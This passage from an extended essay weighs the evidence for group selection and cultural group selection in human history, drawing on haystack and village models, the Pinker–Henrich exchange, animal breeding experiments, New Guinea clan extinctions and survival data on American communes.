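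George Williams made the case against Wynne-Edwards in a 1966 book, and most biologists came to agree with him. Turchin recalls that when he was a graduate student in the early 1980s, only a few heretics believed in group selection. Williams's argument holds even if groups sometimes die out, because individuals are born and die much faster than groups do, so free riders can usually take over a group before it benefits from its members' restraint.

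The British biologist John Maynard Smith modelled the problem in 1964. He imagined mice that live in haystacks. One fertilised female founds a colony in each, and her descendants breed there for several generations. Then the mice leave and mate with mice from other haystacks, and the females found new colonies. Some mice are timid and others aggressive. The aggressive ones take over any haystack that contains both kinds, but a haystack with only timid mice sends out more young than an aggressive one.

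A simplified version without sexual reproduction illustrates the result. Suppose half of all mice are timid and two mice picked at random found each colony. A quarter of the colonies will then be wholly timid, and aggressive mice will take over the other three quarters. Timid mice can keep their share of the population only if a timid colony produces three times as many young as an aggressive one. If five mice found each colony, only one colony in 32 will be wholly timid, and it would have to produce 31 times as many.

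Maynard Smith and others concluded that group selection was possible but needed conditions too special to matter much in practice, such as strictly separate groups and a fixed time for forming new ones. This became the standard view. But the haystack model puts cooperators at a disadvantage by assuming that they vanish from every mixed group before anyone leaves. In the village example, their share falls by only two or three percentage points in a generation. If the mice left their haystacks after one generation, most of the timid ones would survive to leave, and timid colonies would need a much smaller advantage for timidity to spread.

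### Kin selection and group selection as two sets of accounts

While group selection was losing support, biologists took up another explanation of costly help. Kin selection is the spread of a trait through its effects on relatives, who are likely to carry it too. J. B. S. Haldane had explained the idea in 1955 with a rare gene that makes a man jump into a flooded river to save a child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. A man's own child or sibling has an even chance of carrying the gene, so rescuing them saves five copies for each one lost. For a first cousin the gain is very slight. W. D. Hamilton later gave the general condition, which now bears his name:

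r × b > c

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to others, and r is their relatedness to the helper.

The rule also works for the two villages, even if the villagers are not kin. Here c is 0.2, and each cooperator adds 0.01 to the fitness of each of 100 villagers, so b is 1. Relatedness, r, means how much more likely a cooperator is than a free rider to live among cooperators. The average cooperator lives in a village where 68 per cent cooperate and the average free rider in one where 32 per cent do, so r is 0.36. Since 0.36 × 1 is more than 0.2, cooperation spreads. Multiplying the difference, 0.16, by the variance of the trait in the whole population, 0.25, gives 0.040, the same total as the Price equation. When the villages exchange twenty people each, r drops to 0.13, which is below 0.2, and the rule correctly predicts that cooperation will decline.

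One set of accounts attributes the spread of cooperation to groups growing at different rates, and the other attributes it to cooperators helping those who resemble them. Donohue (2003) wrote that biologists widely recognised the two as mathematically equivalent. Cremer and colleagues agree, and add that the dispute between the two camps has not been very fruitful, because groups can favour cooperation only if they differ in composition, and relatedness measures that difference.

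Marín (2026), in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, denies the equivalence, and others hold that it covers many cases but not all. The village example is simple because each extra cooperator adds the same benefit. Where benefits rise faster or slower than that, r, b and c all shift as the population changes, and Cremer and colleagues warn that the simple textbook rule then misleads people about why cooperation lasts. This matters little to the historical argument, because under either set of accounts cooperators have to live mostly among cooperators, and what keeps them there still has to be explained.

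### Pinker's objection and Henrich's reply

In *The False Allure of Group Selection*, the psychologist Steven Pinker (2012) argues against applying group selection to human history. He allows that natural selection could act on groups if they reproduced by splitting, if the new groups faithfully inherited the parent group's traits apart from blind errors, and if the groups then competed over how many of each kind there would be. He argues that human societies meet none of these conditions. People judge a society's success by its size, wealth or power, not by its number of offspring. Leaders create its new institutions deliberately, rather than through blind error. And the success belongs to the society itself, not to a population of its descendants. The Roman Empire took over most of the ancient world, but natural selection would have required it to split off new empires, which split off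 others in turn, until they outnumbered the rest.

Pinker concludes that saying a society spread by group selection adds nothing to a historian's ordinary statement that it had a large tax base, a strong government and a good army. He also argues that if selection among groups had shaped human nature, people would sacrifice themselves spontaneously and without reward, as bees do. Instead, he says, men in tribal warfare prefer low-risk ambushes, and the armies of the First World War had to post soldiers behind the line to shoot anyone who failed to advance. He recalls Williams's remark that a fleet herd of deer is only a herd of fleet deer. A group may do well simply because its members are good at looking after themselves.

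In *Too late*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2012) replied that group selection is one of several accounting systems for evolutionary change. An engineer can calculate a satellite's orbit relative to the centre of the earth or to a passing meteor and get the right answer either way, but using the earth makes the sums far easier. Starting with groups is likewise convenient when warfare destroys whole groups or people migrate towards richer ones. Henrich also denies that cultural evolution needs exact copying or blind variation. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1985 book, which founded the field, contains 38 models. Of these, 19 allow any amount of copying error, and some of the earliest let people use their own insight to improve on what they learn.

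Henrich describes research that began with models of this kind. The economist Samuel Bowles worked out what it would take for costly helping to spread: how much groups would have to differ genetically, how far social norms would have to even out people's chances of leaving children, and how many people would have to die in wars between groups. All three can be checked against evidence, which might prove Bowles wrong. Coren Apicella and her collaborators measured people's willingness to cooperate in 17 camps of the Hadza, who hunt and gather in Tanzania. According to Henrich, camps differed from one another much more than people within a camp did, contrary to what the models of the 1970s had implied. The between-group term depends on this kind of variation. However, a single survey cannot show whether the differences last or whether the more cooperative camps do better.

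Henrich answers the charge that group selection is only a metaphor. He does less to answer Pinker's complaint about what people count when they call a society successful, which is the more serious objection to the argument from history.

### Counting people and counting groups

Biologists use "group selection" in two senses. In the first, as in the village example, they count people. Villages affect how many children each person has, but no village has to split, die or found another. In the second, they count villages and ask which kind splits more often or lasts longer.

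The two counts can disagree. Suppose that the 116 children of the second village grow up, quarrel over the water and split into two villages of 58, each with the same mix of people, while the 164 children of the first village stay together. Only one of the three villages is now mostly cooperative. The Price equation still applies if W now stands for the number of villages descended from each original one, and the average share of cooperators in a village falls from 50 to 37.5 per cent. Yet cooperators have risen to 52.9 per cent of the people. Uncooperative groups could multiply because their members cannot get along. They might also be small and short-lived, which would show up only in a count over a longer period.

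Conquest can reduce the number of groups without reducing the number of people who carry on their customs. When an empire absorbs a village, there is one fewer group, but the villagers may go on having children and teaching them the old customs.

The claim that cooperative societies outlasted their rivals is about groups, so testing it requires counting groups. Evidence that people have more children in cooperative villages would not establish it, and neither would the survival of a cooperative people's descendants if their society had broken up centuries earlier. A researcher would need to know how likely each kind of society was to end in a given period, how often it founded new societies, and how closely those resembled it.

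Some models of selection among individuals include the survival of the group. In *Demography and the tragedy of the commons*, Frank (2010) models a colony whose members compete for shares of what it produces, although competing reduces the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, natural selection then favours a level of cooperation equal to the relatedness of the members, so a relatedness of 0.25 gives a level of 0.25. Frank then assumes that cooperation makes a young colony larger and that larger colonies survive better. In a colony that grows for four generations before sending out migrants, and whose survival is proportional to its size, the favoured level in the founding generation rises from 0.25 to 0.57. It falls back to 0.25 once the colony is mature. Cooperation can therefore be favoured much more strongly than its immediate effects suggest if it keeps a group alive through its early years,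 which is also when a human society is least likely to leave any record.

### Beetles, hens and quail

Experimenters, unlike historians, found all the groups they study and know what became of each. Another reason to prefer experiments is that the usual ways of measuring group selection in the wild sometimes detect it where there is none, and cannot show whether a population will evolve in response (Bashey and Lively 2009). In the laboratory, the experimenter decides which groups reproduce and then measures what happens to their descendants.

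Michael Wade selected among groups of *Tribolium castaneum*, a small flour beetle, in a 1976 experiment. Every 37 days he founded new populations from those with the most adults in one treatment, and from those with the fewest in another. He imposed no group selection on his control populations, where selection among individual beetles could still occur. Marín reports that the group treatments had an effect within three or four generations, and that it was large, sometimes exceeding the control by 200 per cent. Theorists had expected selection among groups to be slow and weak.

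William Muir's *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996) addresses a practical problem in farming. Laying hens that share a cage often peck each other, sometimes to death, and farmers trim their beaks to limit the damage. Starting in 1982 with White Leghorns, Muir put each father's daughters together in one cage, then bred from or rejected the whole family according to how the cage had done. For comparison, he kept an unselected line of hens in individual cages. Among the group-housed hens, deaths within a year fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the sixth, about the same as among the hens kept alone. Marín adds that over those generations the hens' average survival rose from 169 days to 348, and eggs per hen from 91 to 237.

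Craig and Muir (1996) then compared the seventh generation with an unselected stock and a commercial one, housing birds with intact beaks either alone or twelve to a cage. The group-selected birds kept more of their feathers and killed fewer cage-mates than either other stock.

These cage-mates were half-sisters, so a critic can call the result kin selection. In Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson says that a rival method, breeding from the best layer in each cage, produced vicious hens and fewer eggs. He argues that kinship cannot explain why one method worked and the other failed, since both used sisters. Muir's 1996 experiment compared its hens with unselected ones, so it could not have shown that the rival method failed. But Muir, Bijma and Schinckel (2013), in *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental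 results with Japanese quail*, report that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse.

Their quail experiment tested the importance of kinship more directly. They bred two lines for weight at 43 days and calculated each bird's breeding value the same way in both, but housed the lines differently. The sixteen birds in a cage all had the same father in one line, while no two did in the other. Over seventeen rounds of breeding, weight rose by 1.30 grams a round in the line kept in family cages and by 0.13 grams in the line kept in mixed cages. Fewer birds died before weighing in the family cages, 6.6 per cent against 8.5. Aggressive birds in the family cages harmed their own relatives, which lowered the whole family's scores, whereas in the mixed cages they harmed birds from other families. This is much like the difference between separate villages and mixed ones,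 and both camps can cite the result as support.

Groups can also differ without family ties. Wilson and William Swenson started many pots of plants with soil from a single well-blended slurry, so the microbes in each pot were almost identical. They then used the soil under the largest plants to start one line of pots and the soil under the smallest to start another. The lines diverged over several rounds because interactions among the microbes in each pot had magnified tiny differences between pots.

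In all of these experiments, the experimenter creates the conditions that make group selection work by keeping migrants out and discarding the groups that fail. Muir and colleagues write that, in nature, selection among whole groups works best when groups are small, their members are close relatives, few of them migrate, and no survivors of a failed group join another. They think most biologists doubt it because such conditions seem rare. Wilson replies that laboratory groups form much as wild ones might, and that a critic who finds one experiment artificial should run a better one. His reply is somewhat convincing for beetles but less so for ancient states, which took in refugees and captives and seldom lost all their people when they fell.

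### What 280 studies count as evidence

Marín and four colleagues, including Wade, wrote their 2026 review to refute the belief that multilevel selection, meaning selection within and between groups at once, lacks evidence. They searched a scholarly database and found 2,950 articles. They removed those on unrelated subjects, then those without data, and finally 166 that mentioned multilevel selection only as a possible explanation. A second search added 32 articles, bringing the total to 280, of which 180 reported laboratory experiments and 100 reported fieldwork.

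We cannot tell from these numbers how often group selection matters, because the reviewers included articles only if they endorsed it without hedging. They also expect publication bias, since journals are less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The review counts a study as support if it explicitly measured selection at more than one level, even if selection among individuals was much stronger.

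Twenty-one of the field studies estimated how an organism's fitness depends on its own size or a similar trait, and on the average of that trait among its neighbours. Selection among individuals was stronger in ten of them. In others the two were similar, or the group effect was stronger and worked against the individual one. In the earliest of the 21, on the wildflower *Impatiens capensis*, both levels affected the plants' survival and the number of seeds from one type of flower, but only the individual level affected the seeds from the other type. Marín concludes that nobody can generalise about which level is stronger and that researchers have to settle it case by case.

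The review also combines the two kinds of count by including both studies in which whole groups reproduced and studies in which the group only affected how well its members did. Its total of 280 is therefore weak evidence of how often groups themselves outlast one another. Only 30 of the studies were about humans. Of these, 19 were psychological experiments, one analysed marriage records from Utah, and 10 looked for cultural selection among real human groups.

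## How norms spread from one society to another

Group selection requires groups to stay different from one another, and genetic differences between human groups rarely last long because people marry and move between them. Supporters of cultural group selection argue that cultural differences can last longer, since newcomers can learn local customs. They apply group selection to norms, the standards of behaviour that members of a group expect of one another, and to institutions, which add a means of enforcing those standards, such as a court or a council of elders. If the theory is right, it supports the first premise of the argument from history, that societies differed in how well their members cooperated and that these differences were passed on.

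### What holds a norm in place

Conformity, in this theory, is a tendency to do what most people nearby do, whether or not it pays. In the example of the two villages, 80 of 100 people cooperate in one and 20 of 100 in the other. Suppose that ten people move each way in every generation, which leaves 74 and 26 cooperators, and that everyone then watches three villagers picked at random and does what most of them do. In the first village, the chance that at least two of the three cooperate is

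0.74³ + 3 × 0.74² × 0.26 = 0.83

Cooperators therefore recover to 83 per cent in the first village and, by the same calculation, fall to 17 per cent in the second. Over many generations, their shares settle at about 94 and 6 per cent, despite continued migration. If people instead copied one villager at random, the shares would reach 53 and 47 per cent after ten generations. When twenty people move each way, conformity is too weak to keep the villages different, and they slowly become alike.

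Conformity can keep one village uncooperative as firmly as it keeps another cooperative. Punishment can also sustain both useful and useless rules. Suppose following a rule takes 1 unit of effort from each villager, and each punisher takes 0.05 units from anyone who breaks it. With more than 20 punishers, villagers lose more by breaking the rule than by following it, so even selfish people comply. With fewer than 20, the rule lapses. The threshold is the same whether the rule makes people dig irrigation ditches or spend equal effort on a useless monument. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*.

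Societies can settle into different norms more or less by accident. In the theory, punishment and conformity keep a norm in place, and competition among societies tends to make useful norms more common.

Punishing takes effort, which people can save by leaving it to others, so Boyd and Richerson's model assumed that punishers also target people who don't punish. *Group Cooperation without Group Selection* calls this a questionable assumption about real people. A substantial amount of cooperation was already stable in a simpler version of the model, where punishers targeted only free riders. The extra assumption made every norm equally stable, and only then did theorists need competition between groups to explain why cooperative norms are so common.

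Experiments also provide little support for the theory. In economic games where players can see how others are doing, they tend to copy the highest earners, who are often the most selfish, and cooperation falls. If people punish to uphold norms, they should do so even when they have nothing to gain. *What Are Punishment and Reputation for?* (Krasnow, Cosmides and colleagues, 2012) compared this explanation with another, that people punish to get more out of their own dealings with others, in situations where the two predicted different behaviour. Participants' behaviour matched the second explanation in every such test. Self-interested punishers can still make a society cooperative, but they have no reason to enforce a pointless rule.

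The spread of a norm backed by fines is as much evidence for coercion as for cooperation. Early accounts of cultural group selection explained why people sacrifice themselves for their group. Boyd's more recent version predicts only that the norms people follow out of self-interest will tend to benefit the group. A villager who digs because his neighbours would otherwise fine him is more like a reluctant taxpayer than like Darwin's tribesman, who would die rather than betray his comrades.

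### Defeat, migration and imitation

Norms can spread between societies in three ways. In defeat and dispersal, a group loses a war or breaks up, its members scatter, and other groups take its place. In migration, people leave a badly run society for a better one and adopt its norms. In imitation, people stay where they are and copy their more successful neighbours.

Each route has examples. The Comanche of the North American plains took captives in war, and the captives or their children became Comanche within a generation or two. In a 2006 experiment, Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach let people choose between groups that could punish free riders and groups that could not, and players readily moved to the groups that could. Imitation is easiest to see in business. German dye makers hired university-trained chemists, built the first industrial research laboratories and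 dominated the world market by 1900. After the Second World War, British and American firms copied the German arrangements on a large scale.

A society can disappear while its people live on, and a norm can spread without any society disappearing, so the meaning of "survivor" depends on how the norm spreads.

| Route | The losing society | Its people | Its norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defeat and dispersal | Ends | Mostly live on in other groups | Usually end with it |
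| Migration | Shrinks, and may last | Leave and join the other society | Lose followers |
| Imitation | Continues | Stay | Give way to the borrowed ones |

Even a complete list of societies records only the norms lost through defeat and misses those lost when one society copies another. Suppose there are ten societies, two of them cooperative, and five of the others copy those two. All ten survive. A later historian finds seven cooperative societies and three uncooperative ones, and might well wrongly infer that many uncooperative societies had collapsed. Denrell observed that a strategy's record disappears when a firm abandons it, and the same is true when a society abandons a norm. To detect imitation, a researcher needs a dated list of norms showing which societies held each one and when they gave it up.

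A norm can also outlive the society that made it. The merchants of medieval Genoa at first relied on personal reputation to keep traders honest. As they grew rich, checking on one another took too much time, and they turned to formal law on the Roman model, which the Church had preserved in its canon law. Because Roman law outlasted the Roman state, whether Rome counts as a success depends on whether we are comparing states or legal systems.

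Imitation is also selective in a way that has little to do with usefulness. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* compares how two habits might spread among the "gangs" of fishermen who share a territory. Neighbouring gangs can copy the use of radios because they see the antennas on the boats. A good bookkeeping system is invisible to outsiders, so it may spread only because gangs without one tend to fold. Institutions are mostly hard to copy too, since outsiders seldom see all the rules working together, and a new rule does little until many people adopt it. The philosopher Carlos Santana and three co-authors add that less successful groups usually adopt only some of a successful group's traits, as when people blend a foreign religion with their own, and that group selection may not explain which traits they choose.

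Some societies grow relative to others without conquering them, attracting migrants or being imitated. Michael Hout, Andrew Greeley and Melissa Wilde found that some American Protestant churches grew and others shrank during the twentieth century mainly because of how many children their members had. The churches that grew this way did not necessarily treat their members better than the ones that shrank.

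All three routes make societies more alike, so cultural group selection tends to use up the differences it depends on.

### How much societies differ, and for how long

Researchers measure the differences with F, the fraction of all the variation in a trait that lies between groups and not within them (geneticists write it F-ST). In the example of the two villages, F is 0.36. Cooperation spreads if

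group gain / individual cost > (1 − F) / F

The group gain is how much better off the average member of an all-cooperating group is than the average member of a group of free riders. The individual cost is how much worse a cooperator does than a free rider in the same group. The villages had a gain of 0.8 and a cost of 0.2, a ratio of 4, when they needed only 1.8. This requirement is the Price equation in another form, and the required ratio falls sharply as groups become more distinct.

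| F | Group gain needed, as a multiple of the individual cost |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 199 |
| 0.01 | 99 |
| 0.05 | 19 |
| 0.10 | 9 |
| 0.36 | 1.8 |
| 0.60 | 0.7 |

In 2009 Adrian Bell, Richerson and Richard McElreath compared cultural and genetic differences between neighbouring populations. Their cultural data came from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about beliefs, and their genetic data from a standard reference work. Cultural F was about ten times genetic F. At the low end of the table, a tenfold increase from 0.005 to 0.05 cuts the required gain from 199 times the cost to 19 times. Other surveys of nations, religions, and ethnic and political groups consistently give cultural F values above 0.01, and above 0.6 for a few traits.

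These figures make group selection much more plausible for culture than for genes. But Bell and his colleagues surveyed living people, so their data include no vanished groups. If defeat, migration and imitation have been making societies more alike for thousands of years, neighbouring societies may once have differed more than they do now, and the survey would understate the scope for group selection. It could also overstate that scope, since modern states teach millions of children the same things in school, which may make people within each society more alike.

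People's answers to surveys may also differ from their behaviour. The Mukogodo of Kenya say they prefer sons, a norm they probably copied from richer neighbours, yet they still invest more in their daughters.

Behaviour in experiments varies between societies. In one Tanzanian village, Brian Paciotti and colleagues had members of two ethnic groups play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The Sukuma, farmers and herders whose population was expanding, made some of the highest average offers ever recorded, while their neighbours the Pimbwe made quite low offers. The Sukuma also have an elaborate system of village government that the Pimbwe lack. In 16 societies, Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter ran a game in which players could contribute to a common fund and pay to punish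 one another. Cooperation was high where players punished those who gave little, but in some societies they also punished those who gave a lot, and cooperation there was low.

It is less clear that societies hand such differences down. Carmela Guglielmino and colleagues analysed 47 customs in 277 African societies and asked whether each society resembled its relatives by language, its neighbours, or others in similar vegetation. Family, kinship and economic customs followed language strongly, which suggests that people inherited them, and customs of social rank did so moderately. Cooperation looks less stable. Food sharing shows little sign of following ancestry, and some foragers have changed how they cooperate within a single generation. *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective* reports that traits tied to the physical environment, such as technology, change more slowly than those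 tied to social structure.

Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace concluded from their fieldwork that demography and ecology drive differences in cooperation, since even communities with the same norms differed in how they cooperated. If people cooperate more when conditions reward it, two societies may behave differently for as long as they live in different places, without having inherited the difference. A survey would find much the same behaviour whether the difference was inherited or came from local conditions.

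### What happened to the clans of New Guinea

The best count of vanished groups comes from New Guinea, where small clans fought constantly before colonial rule. *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?* (Soltis, Boyd and Richerson, 1995) used ethnographers' records to estimate how often clans died out. According to Turchin, in *The New Guinea Puzzle*, one of the strongest cases was the Mae Enga, whom the anthropologist Mervyn Meggitt had studied. Their clans were dying out at 18 per cent per generation of 25 years. Across the peoples studied, the rate ran from 1.6 to 31.3 per cent, with a median of 16.7. At the median rate, half of all clans would die out in about 95 years.

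A clan typically ended when it lost a war and most of its members scattered to join clans where they had relatives. Soltis and his co-authors calculated that at such rates of extinction, a norm that helped clans survive could spread to most of them in 500 to 1,000 years. A rough estimate gives a similar answer. Suppose a tenth of cooperative clans and a fifth of other clans die out each generation, and the surviving clans split to fill the gaps. The odds that a clan is cooperative then grow by a factor of 0.9 / 0.8, or 1.125, per generation. For the cooperative share to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the odds must grow 81-fold, which takes about 37 generations, or roughly 930 years at 25 years per generation.

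Over so long a time, even small lapses in passing on the norm matter. If one in ten of the surviving cooperative clans also dropped the norm in each generation, the share of cooperative clans would stay at 10 per cent for ever. Norms of cooperation that can change within one generation are therefore unlikely to spread this way. Migration and imitation work faster and may not need such faithful inheritance.

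Meggitt and the other ethnographers did count clans that had disappeared, which is rare in this literature. They must have learned of many earlier wars from survivors, so they may have missed clans that nobody remembered. More importantly, the rates measure how often clans ended, but not whether less cooperative clans ended more often. The 500 to 1,000 years is therefore an estimate of how fast group selection could work if norms decided which clans survived. Extinction can also make a custom universal even if norms don't affect which groups survive. *Modeling Effects of Local Extinctions on Culture Change and Diversity* simulated small Stone Age groups and found that frequent extinctions reduced cultural diversity even though no custom helped its holders.

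Turchin doubts that these wars selected for much. They were mostly fought between clans of the same people, which would have shared much of their culture, so little changed when one clan replaced another. He infers that whole peoples seldom died out, because New Guinea still has more than 1,000 languages. Its mountains and forest kept wars small, whereas on the open Eurasian steppe one people after another spread across thousands of kilometres, and their languages replaced earlier ones. New Guinea could also have this many languages if new ones had formed as quickly as old ones vanished. Turchin's reading is likelier, because languages take many centuries to diverge, but it is still an inference from the languages that survived.

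### Herders of the Upper Nile and northern Kenya

The Nuer, cattle herders in what is now South Sudan, are the standard example of a people spreading at its neighbours' expense. During the nineteenth century they took over much of the land of the Dinka. They killed some Dinka, but many others joined them and became Nuer. Supporters of cultural group selection attribute the expansion to the Nuer's better organisation for war.

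Raymond Kelly's 1985 book *The Nuer Conquest* instead attributes the Nuer's repeated attacks on the Dinka to marriage payments. A Nuer groom's family had to hand over more cattle than a Dinka family did. The Nuer therefore kept larger herds, which needed more pasture in the dry season, and they took it from the Dinka. Organisation may still explain how they won. If Kelly is right, a learned norm did make the Nuer spread, but that norm increased their need for land and had little to do with helping one another.

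The Dinka survived and are still the largest people in South Sudan. The Nuer expansion is famous because it was so dramatic, and much of the evidence comes from anthropologists who wrote long afterwards, above all E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the victors. This one success shows that such replacement can happen, but not how many well-organised herding peoples tried to expand and failed.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, looked for evidence among living people that past competition between cultural groups shaped norms of cooperation. If it did, those norms should favour people with a similar culture, even strangers one will never meet again. The study recorded what 759 people from nine clans of four herding peoples in Kenya (the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana) believed about right conduct and how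 willing they were to cooperate. People were more willing to cooperate with members of other groups whose culture was closer to their own.

This fits an earlier finding about the Turkana by Sarah Mathew and Boyd. Turkana cattle raids bring together 315 men on average, most of them not close relatives. No chief commands them, and neighbours punish cowards. When asked about imaginary raids, Turkana men approved of stealing cattle from another people but strongly disapproved of robbing Turkana from another territory, although their own territory would have gained in both cases. The norm seems to protect the whole people, as one would expect if peoples had competed with each other.

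Other histories could produce the same pattern, however. Groups with similar cultures may also trade and intermarry more, and people may grow to trust those they deal with. Or the cooperation may have come first, with friendly groups copying each other's norms. The four peoples Handley and Mathew studied all survive today, so the study cannot show whether groups with narrower or weaker cooperation disappeared.

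### Has it happened, or could it have?

Supporters of the theory collected this evidence in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, along with cases from wars, churches and business firms. The journal printed 27 commentaries on their article. The reply, *Cultural group selection follows Darwin's classic syllogism for the operation of selection* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016), reduces the case to three conditions. Selection will act on groups if they vary, if the variation is heritable, and if it helps determine which groups succeed.

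Several commentators, including Max Krasnow and Andrew Delton in *The sketch is blank*, objected that this made the theory plausible without showing that the process it describes had happened. Others said that the theory still needed tests on real-world data. Gomila's *Testing the cultural group selection hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* reports fieldwork in two regions where many ethnic groups live side by side. The findings did not support two of the theory's central predictions.

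Richerson and colleagues replied that most commentators accepted that cultural group selection had played some part in human evolution, and that some had supplied further examples. They also accepted that few studies had measured the strength of any of the three routes. Their syllogism is valid, but it would hold even if selection had been very weak. The evidence for its three conditions also comes mostly from different places: questionnaires in modern nations for variation, African kinship customs for inheritance, and wars and companies for success. A direct test would follow one cooperative norm through a single set of groups, including those that ended.

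Another objection is that the theory assumes what it sets out to explain. A group can hardly punish free riders unless enough of its members are already willing to punish them. The theory's supporters answer that the habit could have begun in small groups, where a punisher gained directly from his neighbours' better behaviour, and that larger societies later built on it. This is possible, but it would mean that selection among groups only extended cooperation that already existed.

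People may develop cooperative rules without competition. In the 1970s the fishermen of Alanya, in Turkey, were overfishing. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, they spent about ten years trying out different rules and settled on a system for sharing fishing rights that made cheats easy to catch. They did this without copying a rival village, and without any village dying out. Water users in California likewise worked out limits on pumping from a shared underground basin, and nearby districts later borrowed the arrangement. If societies often reform in this way, many cooperative survivors became cooperative after they were founded. Someone who measured their cooperation today and credited it with their survival would have the order of events backwards.

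Supporters and critics can read the same evidence in opposite ways. Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues studied accounts of 60 cultures and found that people in all of them thought it good to help one's kin and one's group, to return favours and to be brave. Critics take this as a sign that punishment cannot stabilise just any norm, since otherwise some societies would surely have settled on worse ones. Supporters can reply that the societies with worse norms may have died out already. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which norms societies had at the start, and this founding share is also missing from the argument from history as a whole.

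### Societies that grow without reproducing

Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, raises a more basic doubt about whether natural selection can work on societies as it does on animals. He draws on a distinction between three ways of being fit. A microbe that can lie dormant for longer than its competitors succeeds by persisting. A stand of aspens that spreads over a hillside by sending up new trunks succeeds by growing. Rabbits succeed by having offspring that resemble them but differ slightly, which gives selection new variants to work on in every generation. On this view, only reproduction can build complex adaptations such as eyes.

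Societies mostly persist or grow. The biologist Daniel McShea objects that selection among them could produce something complicated only if each society had many daughter societies, which seldom happens. The philosopher Kim Sterelny adds that forager groups had few rivals and lasted a long time, so selection among them would have been slow, yet people adapted quickly to new conditions. He also questions which groups were competing, since people moved so freely between bands that neighbouring bands differed little. Whole peoples with their own language did differ, but they rarely acted as a single group.

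This resembles Pinker's complaint that the Roman Empire grew but did not multiply. It weakens the idea that group selection gradually designed elaborate institutions, and it makes Alanya's decade of trial and error look more typical of how people get them. It weakens the simpler claim that cooperative societies lasted longer or spread further much less, because that claim is only about persistence and growth. Nejad Kourki himself allows that groups can have an interest in growing, and that this may help to explain some of their behaviour.

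McShea grants that his judgement is impressionistic. For a better one, he writes, researchers would need data on how often human societies reproduce, how fast they grow and how long they survive.

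## Communities counted from their founding

Nobody has the data McShea asked for on large societies, but researchers have something close to it for some small ones. An American commune usually had a founding date, a fixed piece of land, known members and a stated purpose, so historians can often follow it from beginning to end. They can also list communes that collapsed almost at once, such as New Harmony in Indiana, which broke up within about two years after the reformer Robert Owen bought it in 1825. Including these failures lets researchers test the second premise of the argument from history, that more cooperative societies lasted or spread more often than others.

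### American communes

The anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 American communes of the nineteenth century in a paper of 2000, drawing on historians' records of failures as well as successes. He found that a secular commune's yearly risk of breaking up was as much as four times that of a religious one. An earlier count by Stephan and Stephan, which Bader, Mencken and Parker (2006), in *Where Have All the Communes Gone?*, summarise, covered 143 communes that operated between 1776 and 1900. In that count 63 per cent of the religious communes lasted ten years, against 17 per cent of the secular ones. If the risk was the same every year, the yearly hazards were

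religious: 1 − 0.63^(1/10) = 4.5 per cent

secular: 1 − 0.17^(1/10) = 16 per cent

This is a ratio of about 3.6, close to Sosis's.

At these rates, nearly a third of religious communes would reach their twenty-fifth year, but only about one in 84 secular communes would. Unsurprisingly, in the sociologist Rosabeth Kanter's sample of 30 nineteenth-century communes, every one that lasted 25 years or more was religious. Those long-lived communes alone don't show what share of the communes founded were religious, or that more than a third of religious communes failed within ten years.

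Every commune depended on its members to work for the common good when they could have left the work to others. Religion is not the same thing as cooperation, so we still need to explain why religious members kept doing this work. One answer is the costly signalling theory of religion. In a review, Sosis and Alcorta report that several scholars had independently concluded that religions solve problems of communication. Anyone can promise to work hard, and members cannot easily tell who means it. A person who gives up alcohol, private property and contact with old friends makes a more believable promise, because a free rider would be unwilling to give up so much.

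In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, Sosis and Bressler (2003) tested this theory on 83 of the communes by recording the constraints and rituals each imposed on its members. Religious communes imposed more than twice as many as secular ones. The religious communes that imposed more lasted longer, but among secular communes the number had no effect on longevity.

Costly signalling alone cannot explain this contrast, because a ban on tobacco should deter free riders whether or not members believe God ordered it. Sosis and Bressler turned to the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that religious belief makes rules sacred and so puts them beyond ordinary argument. Members of a secular commune can ask what good the ban does, and may leave if they find the answer unconvincing. The sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge similarly argued that religious communes promise their main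 reward in the next life, so nobody can check whether members receive it.

Another reason may be that most secular communes ended so quickly that there was little difference in lifespan for the number of demands to explain. The evidence is also thinner than for the comparison of religious and secular communes, because Sosis and Bressler needed records of each commune's rules, and a commune that lasted a few months is less likely to have left any. Long-lived communes also had more time to add rules, which could account for some of the link between strictness and longevity among religious communes.

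### The religious advantage in modern communes

Bader and colleagues checked whether religion still helped communes survive in the late twentieth century. They took the communes in a 1995 directory and looked for each one in the 2000 edition, then in newsletters, on the internet and in phone directories. They wrote to the 151 they still could not trace and got 55 replies. In all, they learned the fate of 454 communes, of which 85 had disbanded. Among these 454, 86 per cent of the religious communes had survived, compared with 78 per cent of the others. At these rates, about 3 per cent of the remaining religious communes and 5 per cent of the remaining others disbanded each year, a much smaller gap than in the nineteenth century.

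A study of the survivors alone would have missed most of this. Religious communes made up 45 per cent of the sample in 1995 and, by the same figures, 47 per cent of the communes still active in 2000. A visitor that year would have found a small secular majority and could easily have concluded that religion did nothing for a commune, or even harmed it.

When the researchers allowed for other differences between communes, the religious advantage was no longer statistically significant. Size, age and owning the land did predict survival, and a commune that owned its land had two and a half times the odds of surviving. Bader and colleagues' conclusion that earlier writers on the subject had almost invariably been wrong is too strong. In the raw figures, being religious multiplied a commune's odds of survival by about 1.8, and in the fuller analysis the estimate was still about 1.5. But that analysis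 could use only 233 communes, because many entries lacked some information, and so few of those communes ended that a real effect of this size could easily fail to reach significance.

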